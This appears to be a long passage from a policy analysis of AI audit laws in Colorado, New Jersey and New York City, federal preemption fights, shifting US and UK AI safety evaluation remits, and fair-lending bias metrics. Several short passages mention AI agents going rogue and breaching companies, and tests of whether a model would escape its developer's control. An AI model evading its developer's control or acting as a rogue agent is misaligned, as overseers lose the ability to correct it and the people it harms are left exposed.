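Colorado had several reasons to retreat from its AI act before the federal government intervened. Governor Polis expressed doubts 19 months before the executive order, and BSA had marked up the act a year before the order. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Polis and Weiser, who would have enforced the act, both worried that different rules in each state would hold back the technology sector. EPIC, a privacy group that criticised the repeal, says in *Colorado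 Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Polis supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weiser opposed.

The working group's proposal is the best evidence that the lawsuit did not determine the new law's terms. The group released it in mid-March 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon report that legislators adopted it almost word for word. But the executive order could have influenced the proposal, because the group was still working when Trump signed the order.

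Federal pressure is more useful for explaining the timing. Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on a substantial rewrite, and in late April they still had not introduced a bill based on the group's proposal. They introduced one a week after the Justice Department intervened and passed it in less than two weeks. But their session was due to end in mid-May and the old act to take effect on June 30, so they had reason to hurry anyway.

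The sponsors emphasized the burden on business. One said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that the bill protected consumers "while not being onerous on developers or the businesses who use AI technology". Democratic politicians might prefer that explanation to admitting they had given way to President Trump. But Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement, and the lopsided votes suggest a compromise that many original supporters accepted.

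Of the changes, the removal of every reference to algorithmic discrimination looks most like a response to Washington, because the executive order and the Justice Department had both attacked that phrase. To cut costs alone, legislators could have dropped the annual assessments and kept the duty of care. But businesses had also objected that the duty of care was vague, so its removal could be a response to them or to federal pressure. Cost and the governor's doubts probably made a major rollback likely, and federal pressure probably helped legislators agree on one that spring.

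### Why the insurance law survived the repeal

The 2026 act relies on Colorado's 2021 insurance law, which targets racial gaps that insurers' costs do not explain. Insurers subject to that law automatically comply with the new act in their insurance business, but not in hiring. The legislature also gave the insurance commissioner new authority to write rules about customer notices, so it probably did not want to stop state law from addressing racial gaps altogether.

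The insurance law covers one industry, whose regulator introduced duties gradually and has not yet required a particular racial test. The AI act would have imposed its duties on companies in many industries on a single day, and some of those companies, including AI developers, had no comparable regulator. Opponents of the act therefore had a deadline to organise around and a cost they could estimate.

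### New Jersey's rule and the suit against it

New Jersey moved in the opposite direction on December 15, 2025, four days after Executive Order 14365, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers employment, housing, home lending, contracts and public accommodations (places open to the public). Romero describes the rule mainly from a complaint by the Mortgage Bankers Association, which is asking a court to strike it down, so the description may make the rule sound harsher than it is.

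According to the association, someone challenging a lender's policy can use national, state or census figures instead of figures for the lender's own applicants. This choice can affect whether the figures show a gap. Suppose a lender requires an income of $60,000, which 75% of white households and 50% of Black households in the state have. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is then 0.67. But people with lower incomes rarely apply, because the lender advertises the requirement. If 96% of white applicants and 95% of Black applicants meet it, the ratio is 0.99.

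New Jersey's approach has support in federal employment law. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court let a woman use national figures to challenge Alabama's height and weight minimums for prison guards. The Court reasoned that figures for actual applicants might be misleading because people who knew they were too short might not apply. This reasoning fits the advertised income requirement, but it fits a credit model less well because potential applicants do not know what score they would get and no census table can supply it.

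Population figures can also mislead in the other direction because they include people who do not want a mortgage. The association says the rule also does not require the gap to be large or statistically meaningful. If that is correct, a lender might have to justify a policy because of a trivial difference, which strengthens the objection that almost everything has a disparate impact.

The rule also changes who must prove the last step of a disparate impact case. Under federal employment law and HUD's 2013 housing rule, the challenger has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. In housing and home lending, New Jersey requires the business to prove that no such alternative exists, according to the complaint. The lender can investigate more easily, since a rejected applicant has neither the loan records nor the software to build an alternative model. But a lender can never try every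 possible model, so courts would have to decide how thorough a search is enough. A lender that had not searched would have little evidence to offer.

State officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision-making tools apply to lending. New Jersey therefore regulates these tools under its general discrimination law, and a lender that replaces loan officers with a model is still subject to the rule. From Romero's description, the rule does not appear to impose a testing schedule like the one in Colorado's 2024 act, but its burden of proof gives companies a strong reason to test. The association says every member that lends in the state must now pay to check for uneven results, a claim that is credible even though it helps the association's case.

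The association sued in federal court in New Jersey on September 3, 2026. It argues that the rule violates equal protection by pushing lenders to make race-conscious decisions, and that the Fair Housing Act and ECOA override it. Its best evidence may be a passage stating that an interest in diversity or in better access for underrepresented groups can justify a challenged practice. Like Colorado's exemption, this passage lets opponents argue that the state favours some uses of race over others.

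The ECOA argument is harder to make because the statute displaces only inconsistent state laws, and the CFPB cannot treat a law as inconsistent if it finds that the law gives applicants greater protection. A lender could comply with both ECOA and the rule by replacing one neutral requirement with another. The association needs to show that the rule would lead lenders to consider race in ways that federal law forbids, so this claim depends heavily on the same reasoning as the constitutional one.

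The association wants the court to block the whole rule, or at least the parts on housing and home lending. Blocking only those parts would leave the rule in force for employers. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the case the day after it was filed.

### New York City's audit without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to report a numerical measure of bias in hiring and promotion software, but does not set a value that the measure must meet. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in these decisions. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had it independently audited for bias within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

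The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 30% of white men, the group it selects most often, and 18% of Black women, the published ratio for Black women is 0.60. The employer can keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. But a rejected candidate might use the published figure in a discrimination suit under another law.

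Many tools score people instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a gap among the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The published ratio is 240 / 260 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 70 men and 30 women, the ratio for interviews is 30 / 70 = 0.43.

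Few employers appear to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The others did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it dominates or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so one with a bad audit result could conclude that it didn't have to publish because a recruiter was involved.

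Enforcement has been weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints is unlikely to work well here, because candidates often cannot tell that software rejected them or that an audit is missing.

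Local Law 144 may have attracted less opposition because it costs most employers little. It is also harder to attack on equal protection grounds than Colorado's 2024 act, since it does not require employers to change a tool because of race. Having to publish a ratio puts less pressure on employers than a legal duty to prevent the gap it measures, though an opponent could still argue that publication pushes them to improve the ratio. The city's rules contain the formula for the ratio, so the EEOC's planned withdrawal of the 1978 Guidelines would not remove it.

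### Can Washington override these laws?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. After Executive Order 14365, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) told employers that existing state rules were still in effect and that they should keep complying. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress has not enacted one.

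On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Implied preemption means that a federal law displaces a state law without an explicit provision, for example because a company cannot obey both. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the law the FTC used as its example. EPIC argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the FTC's view, so the statement might discourage state AI laws without having much legal force.

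Congress could do much more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for the companies that use AI. Most of the audit laws discussed here would therefore probably survive it:

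| Law | Who has the duties | Likely effect of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act | Developers and deployers | Deployers' notices probably survive; developers' duty to disclose known risks is less secure |
| Colorado's insurance law | Insurers | Probably survives, because it regulates insurers' use of data and models |
| New Jersey's rule | Lenders, employers, landlords and others | Probably survives as part of a general discrimination law |
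| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Probably survives, because the duty to obtain an audit falls on the tool's user |

Much depends on how courts read "developer". A large employer that built its own hiring software might argue that it is a developer and that New York can no longer require an outside audit. A company that bought similar software from a vendor would have a weaker argument.

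The bill may also change. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan called for a version that would set a national minimum and let states keep stronger protections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. Trahan's approach would require deciding which laws are stronger, and audits are difficult to rank. New York City's law requires a published ratio but allows any result, while a law like Colorado's 2024 act requires companies to prevent unlawful gaps without specifying a ratio.

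## Are AI safety evaluations exposed to the same kind of reversal?

Colorado, New Jersey and New York City regulate software that makes decisions about people. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, also test for faults that have little to do with hiring or lending. They check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, sway voters or escape its developer's control. Since January 2025 the US government has dropped some kinds of test, expanded others and, in a few cases, begun to look for the opposite fault. The lending case is therefore a good guide to only some of these tests.

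### The end of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reports covered training plans, how developers protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order called for results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events, and models' ability to copy themselves.

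In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Companies could still run the same tests, but they no longer had to report the results to the government.

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The ideological complaint fits the order's passages on equity and civil rights much better than its request for results on biological weapons, but revoking the order removed both. A test that few politicians object to can disappear because it is in the same legal instrument as one that many of them dislike.

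### New remits for the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test models, mostly with developers' voluntary cooperation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The centre-left Labour Party was in power, so a government can drop bias as a subject of a safety institute's work without opposing discrimination law.

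The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models. That September it published a comparison of American models with ones from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The center tested the models' security and still measured political slant, though only slant toward an adversary, by counting how often each model repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. It found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

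The center has since weakened for reasons closer to shortage than to reversal. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. By August the center had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why.

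The White House recently asked the center to report to it informally, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. The center also has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). The new name alone doesn't change any tests, but when results go unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which tests the center still runs.

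### The risk framework

Many organisations take their vocabulary for AI testing from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the guide's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST still described the revision as in progress in August 2026, and it does not appear to have published a new version since.

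The effect depends largely on how literally NIST follows the instruction. The 2023 text mentions diversity, equity and inclusion in its advice about the staff who assess AI risks. It separately lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. If NIST deleted only the staffing advice, companies would still have federal guidance that treats bias as something to measure.

NIST has continued its less contentious work. In July 2026 it launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that developers have not seen elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft guide to attacks on AI systems and ways to limit the damage. The guide focuses on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

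### Hacking tests expanded

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought back part of what he had revoked. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

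| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report by law | Cooperate if they choose |
| Models covered | Above a published amount of training computation | Above a classified level of hacking ability |
| Risks tested | Biological weapons, hacking, influence, self-copying | Hacking |
| Main agency | Commerce Department | NSA |

The new order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The White House reportedly edited it to meet industry concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White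 House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping a hacking test secret makes sense because publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. A secret test is also easier to abandon, because few people would know it had stopped.

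The second order came less than seventeen months after the first was revoked. Federal agencies have made no comparable move to restore disparate impact. The simplest explanation is that the administration objected to the first order's mandatory reports and social aims, but never denied that a model's hacking ability was worth knowing.

### Which tests are most exposed?

The table sorts the main kinds of evaluation by how likely a government is to declare the measured quantity illegitimate, not by how serious the risks are.

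| What the test measures | Exposure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | High | Britain's institute dropped it; federal agencies now treat some corrections for it as a fault |
| Misinformation | High | The White House ordered NIST to remove the word from its framework |
| Political slant | High | The US government tests for it in Chinese models and forbids it in models it buys |
| Persuasion | Moderate | British researchers still measure it, but the subject is close to political speech |
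| Biological capability | Low | It remained in both institutes' new remits |
| Hacking ability | Low | Federal testing expanded in 2026 |
| Loss of control | Uncertain | Recent incidents raised concern, but the federal government relies mainly on companies |

Misinformation evaluations are vulnerable to legal challenge as well as political reversal. In a comment to the FTC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites several failed attempts to make platforms state their views on politically fraught topics. One was a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled misinformation, which a federal appeals court ruled against in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state that required AI developers to define and measure misinformation could face the same objection.

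Concern about misinformation can survive under another name. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, reports that American models draw disproportionately on state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment supporting the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy, calls for labels on answers that rely heavily on sources controlled by hostile governments. To comply, a developer would need to trace false or slanted claims to their sources, which is much of what a misinformation team does.

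Britain still tests how persuasive AI models are. Researchers from the AI Security Institute helped run a 2025 study of how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people on political issues. The methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Politicians on either side therefore have a reason to keep testing, but a government that disliked the result could portray the work as policing political argument.

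Exposure to reversal is hardest to judge for tests of loss of control, but neglect seems a greater danger to them. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the subject seemed likely to become partisan. But after AI agents went rogue in summer 2026, the president asked leading companies in September to join a voluntary safety pact based on "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will monitor them, ABC News reported. Testing under the June order covers hacking, which an escaping model might use, but not whether a model would try to escape.

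### The order on "woke AI"

An opposing metric is still mostly hypothetical in credit, but the federal government adopted one for its own AI purchases on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

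The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A developer could avoid that error by drawing the Founding Fathers accurately, and still correct for bias by showing both men and women when a user asks for "a chief executive". But the order also objects to the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which might cover the images of executives too. A developer that once measured whether its images showed too few women now has to consider whether correcting that would count as a fault.

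In guidance issued on December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies to collect documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and to give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

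The order is incomplete as an evaluation regime. It provides for a body to check compliance and a consequence for failing, but it sets no score for neutrality and no method of measuring it. FDD complains that agencies cannot inspect the data or sources behind the models they buy, so vendors will supply most of the evidence about themselves. The order also applies only to federal purchases, so a company can sell a different version to everyone else.

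### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed on July 1, would also reach private customers. It applies the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under a 1983 test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something likely to affect that consumer's decisions.

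As the law firm Steptoe explains the argument, companies market AI as a tool for solving problems, so customers reasonably expect the most accurate output the technology allows. A developer that deliberately steers the output towards another goal without telling customers therefore misleads them, whatever its motive, even if it was obeying a state law. Ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot's invented facts, are not deceptive by themselves. A company can avoid liability with a disclosure, but a general disclaimer in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

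Supporters can make a good case for this where chatbots answer factual questions. Users cannot see what a developer has trained a model to prefer, and the FTC cites one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, they accept answers without checking them. If a company secretly trained its model to misstate crime figures or vaccine risks for a political purpose, most people would want to know. The rule would also apply to distortions that favour the right. FDD calls the proposal "an important step", but wants it to cover hidden foreign influence as well.

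The theory is weaker when it assumes that reducing bias reduces accuracy. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC wrongly assumes any attempt to reduce discrimination distorts the output. The ACLU mentions a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women, regardless of qualifications, because men looked for jobs more aggressively. The algorithm may have predicted behaviour accurately, but correcting it would give better recommendations to an employer looking for the best candidate.

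A model also has no neutral state from which developers steer it, because they choose its training data and reward some answers over others at every stage. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the technology law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands both this process and the meaning of "accurate". The objection is stronger for advice, summaries and pictures, which often have no single correct version, than for questions with checkable answers.

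Critics who agree on little else object to the government judging what AI may say. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from a digital rights group, warns against making the state an "arbiter of truth". *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (R Street Institute, 2026), from a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's concern about conflicting state laws but opposes federal policing of algorithms' speech. The ACLU would protect a developer's choices about what a chatbot says, much as courts protect a newspaper's choices, but would let states regulate a model that decides who gets a job.

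In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty, who advised a former FTC chair, reads the statement more narrowly. He points out that it covers what companies claim about their models, so a developer may make a left-leaning chatbot if it discloses the leaning. He doubts that every AI product implicitly promises neutrality. In an earlier case about tractors, the commission refused to treat merely selling a product as a promise that it was safe, because that would have expanded deception "virtually without limits". If the commission now accepts such implied promises, a later commission could use them against companies that misuse customers' data or favour advertisers in their recommendations.

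### Can one company obey both?

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants, and has three versions of its model. The table shows how many of each version's recommended applicants go on to do the job well.

| Version | Recommended people who do well | Adverse impact ratio | Under a state disparate impact law | Under the FTC's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.70 | Risky, because another version works as well with a smaller gap | No steering |
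| Adjusted | 80% | 0.82 | Probably lawful | Little to object to, because customers lose no accuracy |
| Heavily adjusted | 78% | 0.90 | Probably lawful, but not clearly required | Deceptive unless the vendor tells its customers |

The two duties conflict less than the FTC suggests. Disparate impact law generally requires a company to adopt an alternative only if it serves the company's purpose, and a less accurate model may not. A vendor that chose the adjusted version could comply with state law and give customers what they paid for.

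Real vendors rarely know their figures so exactly. A vendor facing a claim in New Jersey, where businesses must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, might choose the heavily adjusted version to be safe. According to PPC Land (2026), the FTC also targets Colorado's 2026 act in its statement, and developers can be liable under that act too. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) advises lenders to consider whether the FTC could describe their bias testing and adjustments as suppressing accuracy. Testing alone should be safe, because it doesn't change any output.

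A vendor could avoid liability under the FTC's theory by prominently telling customers that it had given up some accuracy to narrow a racial gap. But a rejected white applicant could quote that notice as evidence of disparate treatment, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's broader view it would be strong evidence. The vendor might decide it is safer not to adjust the model, or not to measure the gap at all.

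Moriarty notes that a company can obey both federal and state law by making the disclosure, which also undermines the claim that federal law overrides the state laws. The FTC therefore has to argue that the state laws obstruct the purposes of Congress. Courts have narrowed that argument in recent decades, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson once called it "an incoherent doctrine".

The statement remains a proposal. Executive Order 14365 set a March deadline, which the FTC missed by almost four months. The commission stopped taking comments on July 31, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Later commissioners could withdraw a final version as easily as they could the FTC's August statement on disparate impact.

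### Laws outside the president's control

California adopted the training-compute threshold from Executive Order 14110 after the order was revoked. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same amount that triggered a report to the Commerce Department under the order. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

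The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with making weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. It does not list social bias or misinformation. In December 2025, New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

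Executive Order 14365 singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and did not mention California's law on catastrophic risk. This fits the idea that rules about bias attract more federal opposition than rules about catastrophe. But California's law also costs less to follow, and Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had endorsed it. These two facts could explain much of the law's survival, even if what each law measures made no difference.

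Congress is a more serious threat to these laws than the president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a larger bill, as Moriarty recounts. But the narrower FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules for developers in three areas, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. A bill that left most audits of hiring and lending software alone could therefore still restrict the states' main safety laws, although Congress might well keep a national version of the same duties.

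The European Union has delayed some of its AI rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including ones that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Providers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and they now start in December 2027 for most such uses. The Commission gave practical reasons, mainly that the technical standards companies needed were late.

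The delay is therefore closer to a shortage than to a reversal, since the EU has not said that bias is the wrong thing to look for. The effect is similar for now, because companies have no duty under the act to examine for bias during the delay. Separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. A code of practice for those developers covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. As in the United States, capability tests went ahead while bias tests were delayed, but in Europe the reason seems to be missing paperwork more than politics.

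### Where the comparison with lending fails

The equal protection objection to disparate impact does not apply to capability tests. A test of biological capability might compare how well novices complete laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, and nobody has to record the novices' race or change a result because of it. A government that wanted to end the test could say it was expensive or inaccurate, but would have trouble arguing that reducing the risk of biological weapons was an illegitimate aim.

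A developer could also use free speech arguments like the one xAI made against Colorado to challenge a law that required it to remove dangerous instructions from its model's answers. A requirement to run a test and report the result should be easier to defend, particularly if the result is a fact about hacking or weapons instead of an opinion about politics.

Capability tests also differ in who sets the standard. In lending, statutes and regulations defined what was unlawful, and lenders tested their models against that definition. AI developers usually decide for themselves what result would be too dangerous. A developer might promise to hold back any model that raises novices' success at a laboratory task by at least 20 percentage points, find that its next model raises it by 25, and change the limit to 30. California's law would require the developer to publish and explain the change,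 but would not forbid it.

Companies can reverse a metric without government action. In April 2025, although no law had changed, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks under its safety framework and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and other policies.

Capability tests have less legal protection than disparate impact analysis. When federal agencies abandoned disparate impact, Title VII and the Fair Housing Act remained, and workers and borrowers could still sue. But Congress had passed no law that specifically required the reports under Executive Order 14110, and no private person could sue to obtain a developer's results on biological weapons. Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness, because it creates no enforceable rights and a later president can revoke it without Congress.

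A missed AI safety test is also harder to make up for than a missed lending review. If a lender keeps its records, an examiner can calculate the racial gap years later and the lender can compensate the people it harmed. A developer that has kept an old model can also test it later, but by then customers may have used it for years. If the developer published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep a copy.

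## Can one test serve under opposing legal views?

A lender that tests a credit model cannot know which view of discrimination the next regulator or judge to examine the results will hold. Some measurements are useful under any of these views. Suppose a lender tries two models on the same 10,000 white and 10,000 Black applicants. So that it can run every test, suppose it also knows which applicants would repay a loan, and that they number 9,000 of the white applicants and 8,500 of the Black applicants.

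| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 7,000 (70%) | 6,800 (68%) |
| Black applicants approved | 4,900 (49%) | 5,600 (56%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Total loans | 11,900 | 12,400 |
| Borrowers who default | 595 (5.0%) | 632 (5.1%) |

### Gaps in approvals and prices

The simplest test compares outcomes. Model A's approval gap is 70 − 49 = 21 percentage points, and model B's is 12. The ratios of approval rates are 49 / 70 = 0.70 and 56 / 68 = 0.82, so only A falls below the four-fifths rule's 0.80. For scores or prices, a lender can use the standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If Black borrowers pay 12% on average, white borrowers pay 11%, and the standard deviation is four points, the result is 0.25.

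For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test their models. Lenders used both measures, but regulators had never told them exactly how to test or how large a gap was too large.

The test keeps a use even if a government rejects disparate impact, because a gap can still serve as evidence of intent.

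### Accuracy and calibration by group

A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted risks match the group's actual default rates, so that about 8% of those given an 8% risk default. To test this, the lender sorts each group's borrowers into bands by predicted risk and compares the predicted and actual default rates in each band. Suppose that in model A's 8% band, 8% of white borrowers default but only 6% of Black borrowers do. The model overstates Black borrowers' risk, and the lender is probably refusing some Black applicants who would have been profitable.

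Calibration alone is not enough. In the invented example, 15% of Black applicants would default. A model that gave every Black applicant a 15% risk would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but it would not distinguish reliable applicants from unreliable ones. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 12% would therefore reject every Black applicant, including the reliable ones.

The lender therefore also needs to measure how well the model ranks people within each group. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If model A's AUC is 0.78 for white applicants and 0.68 for Black applicants, it is worse at picking out reliable Black borrowers than reliable white ones, perhaps because Black applicants'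 credit files contain less information.

One lawyer told Black and colleagues that their institution compared each group's predicted defaults with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not worsen the disparity. That check would miss a model that gives everyone in a group the same score.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that fair lending law has focused too narrowly on equal outcomes and neglected how accurately lenders predict risk for different groups. Their argument is useful to a lender facing a legal reversal, because inaccurate predictions cost money whether or not the law restricts gaps in approval rates. But improving accuracy can conflict with equalizing outcomes, since better data about one group might reveal more bad risks than good ones and widen the approval gap.

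### Creditworthy applicants refused

The third test asks how often the lender turns away people who would have repaid:

false negative rate = refused applicants who would have repaid / all applicants who would have repaid

Model A approves 6,650 of the 9,000 creditworthy white applicants and 4,655 of the 8,500 creditworthy Black applicants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy white applicants refused | 2,350 (26.1%) | 2,540 (28.2%) |
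| Creditworthy Black applicants refused | 3,845 (45.2%) | 3,192 (37.6%) |
| Gap | 19.1 points | 9.3 points |

This test counts only people who would have repaid, so it avoids one objection to comparing approval rates, which is that the groups may differ in their ability to repay. It also shows that the lender is losing 6,195 good customers under model A and 5,732 under model B.

A real lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can check credit bureau records to see how refused applicants handled similar loans elsewhere, or approve a small random sample of people just below the cut-off. The first method misses people who could not borrow anywhere, and the second costs the lender money when people in the sample default.

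### Proxies for race

A model that never receives an applicant's race may still receive facts that reveal it. The lender can measure this by training a second model to predict race from the credit model's inputs. If the second model has an AUC near 0.5, the inputs reveal almost nothing about race. A high AUC is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove a fault, because ordinary facts such as income also differ between groups.

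The lender next needs to find out whether a suspicious variable predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to race. It can run the corrected version of Colorado's draft insurance test, with actual defaults as the outcome, and see whether the variable keeps its weight once race is added. The chain-store variable in the earlier car loan example would lose its weight, while a record of late rent would keep much of it if, within each race, people who paid late defaulted more often than people who paid on time.

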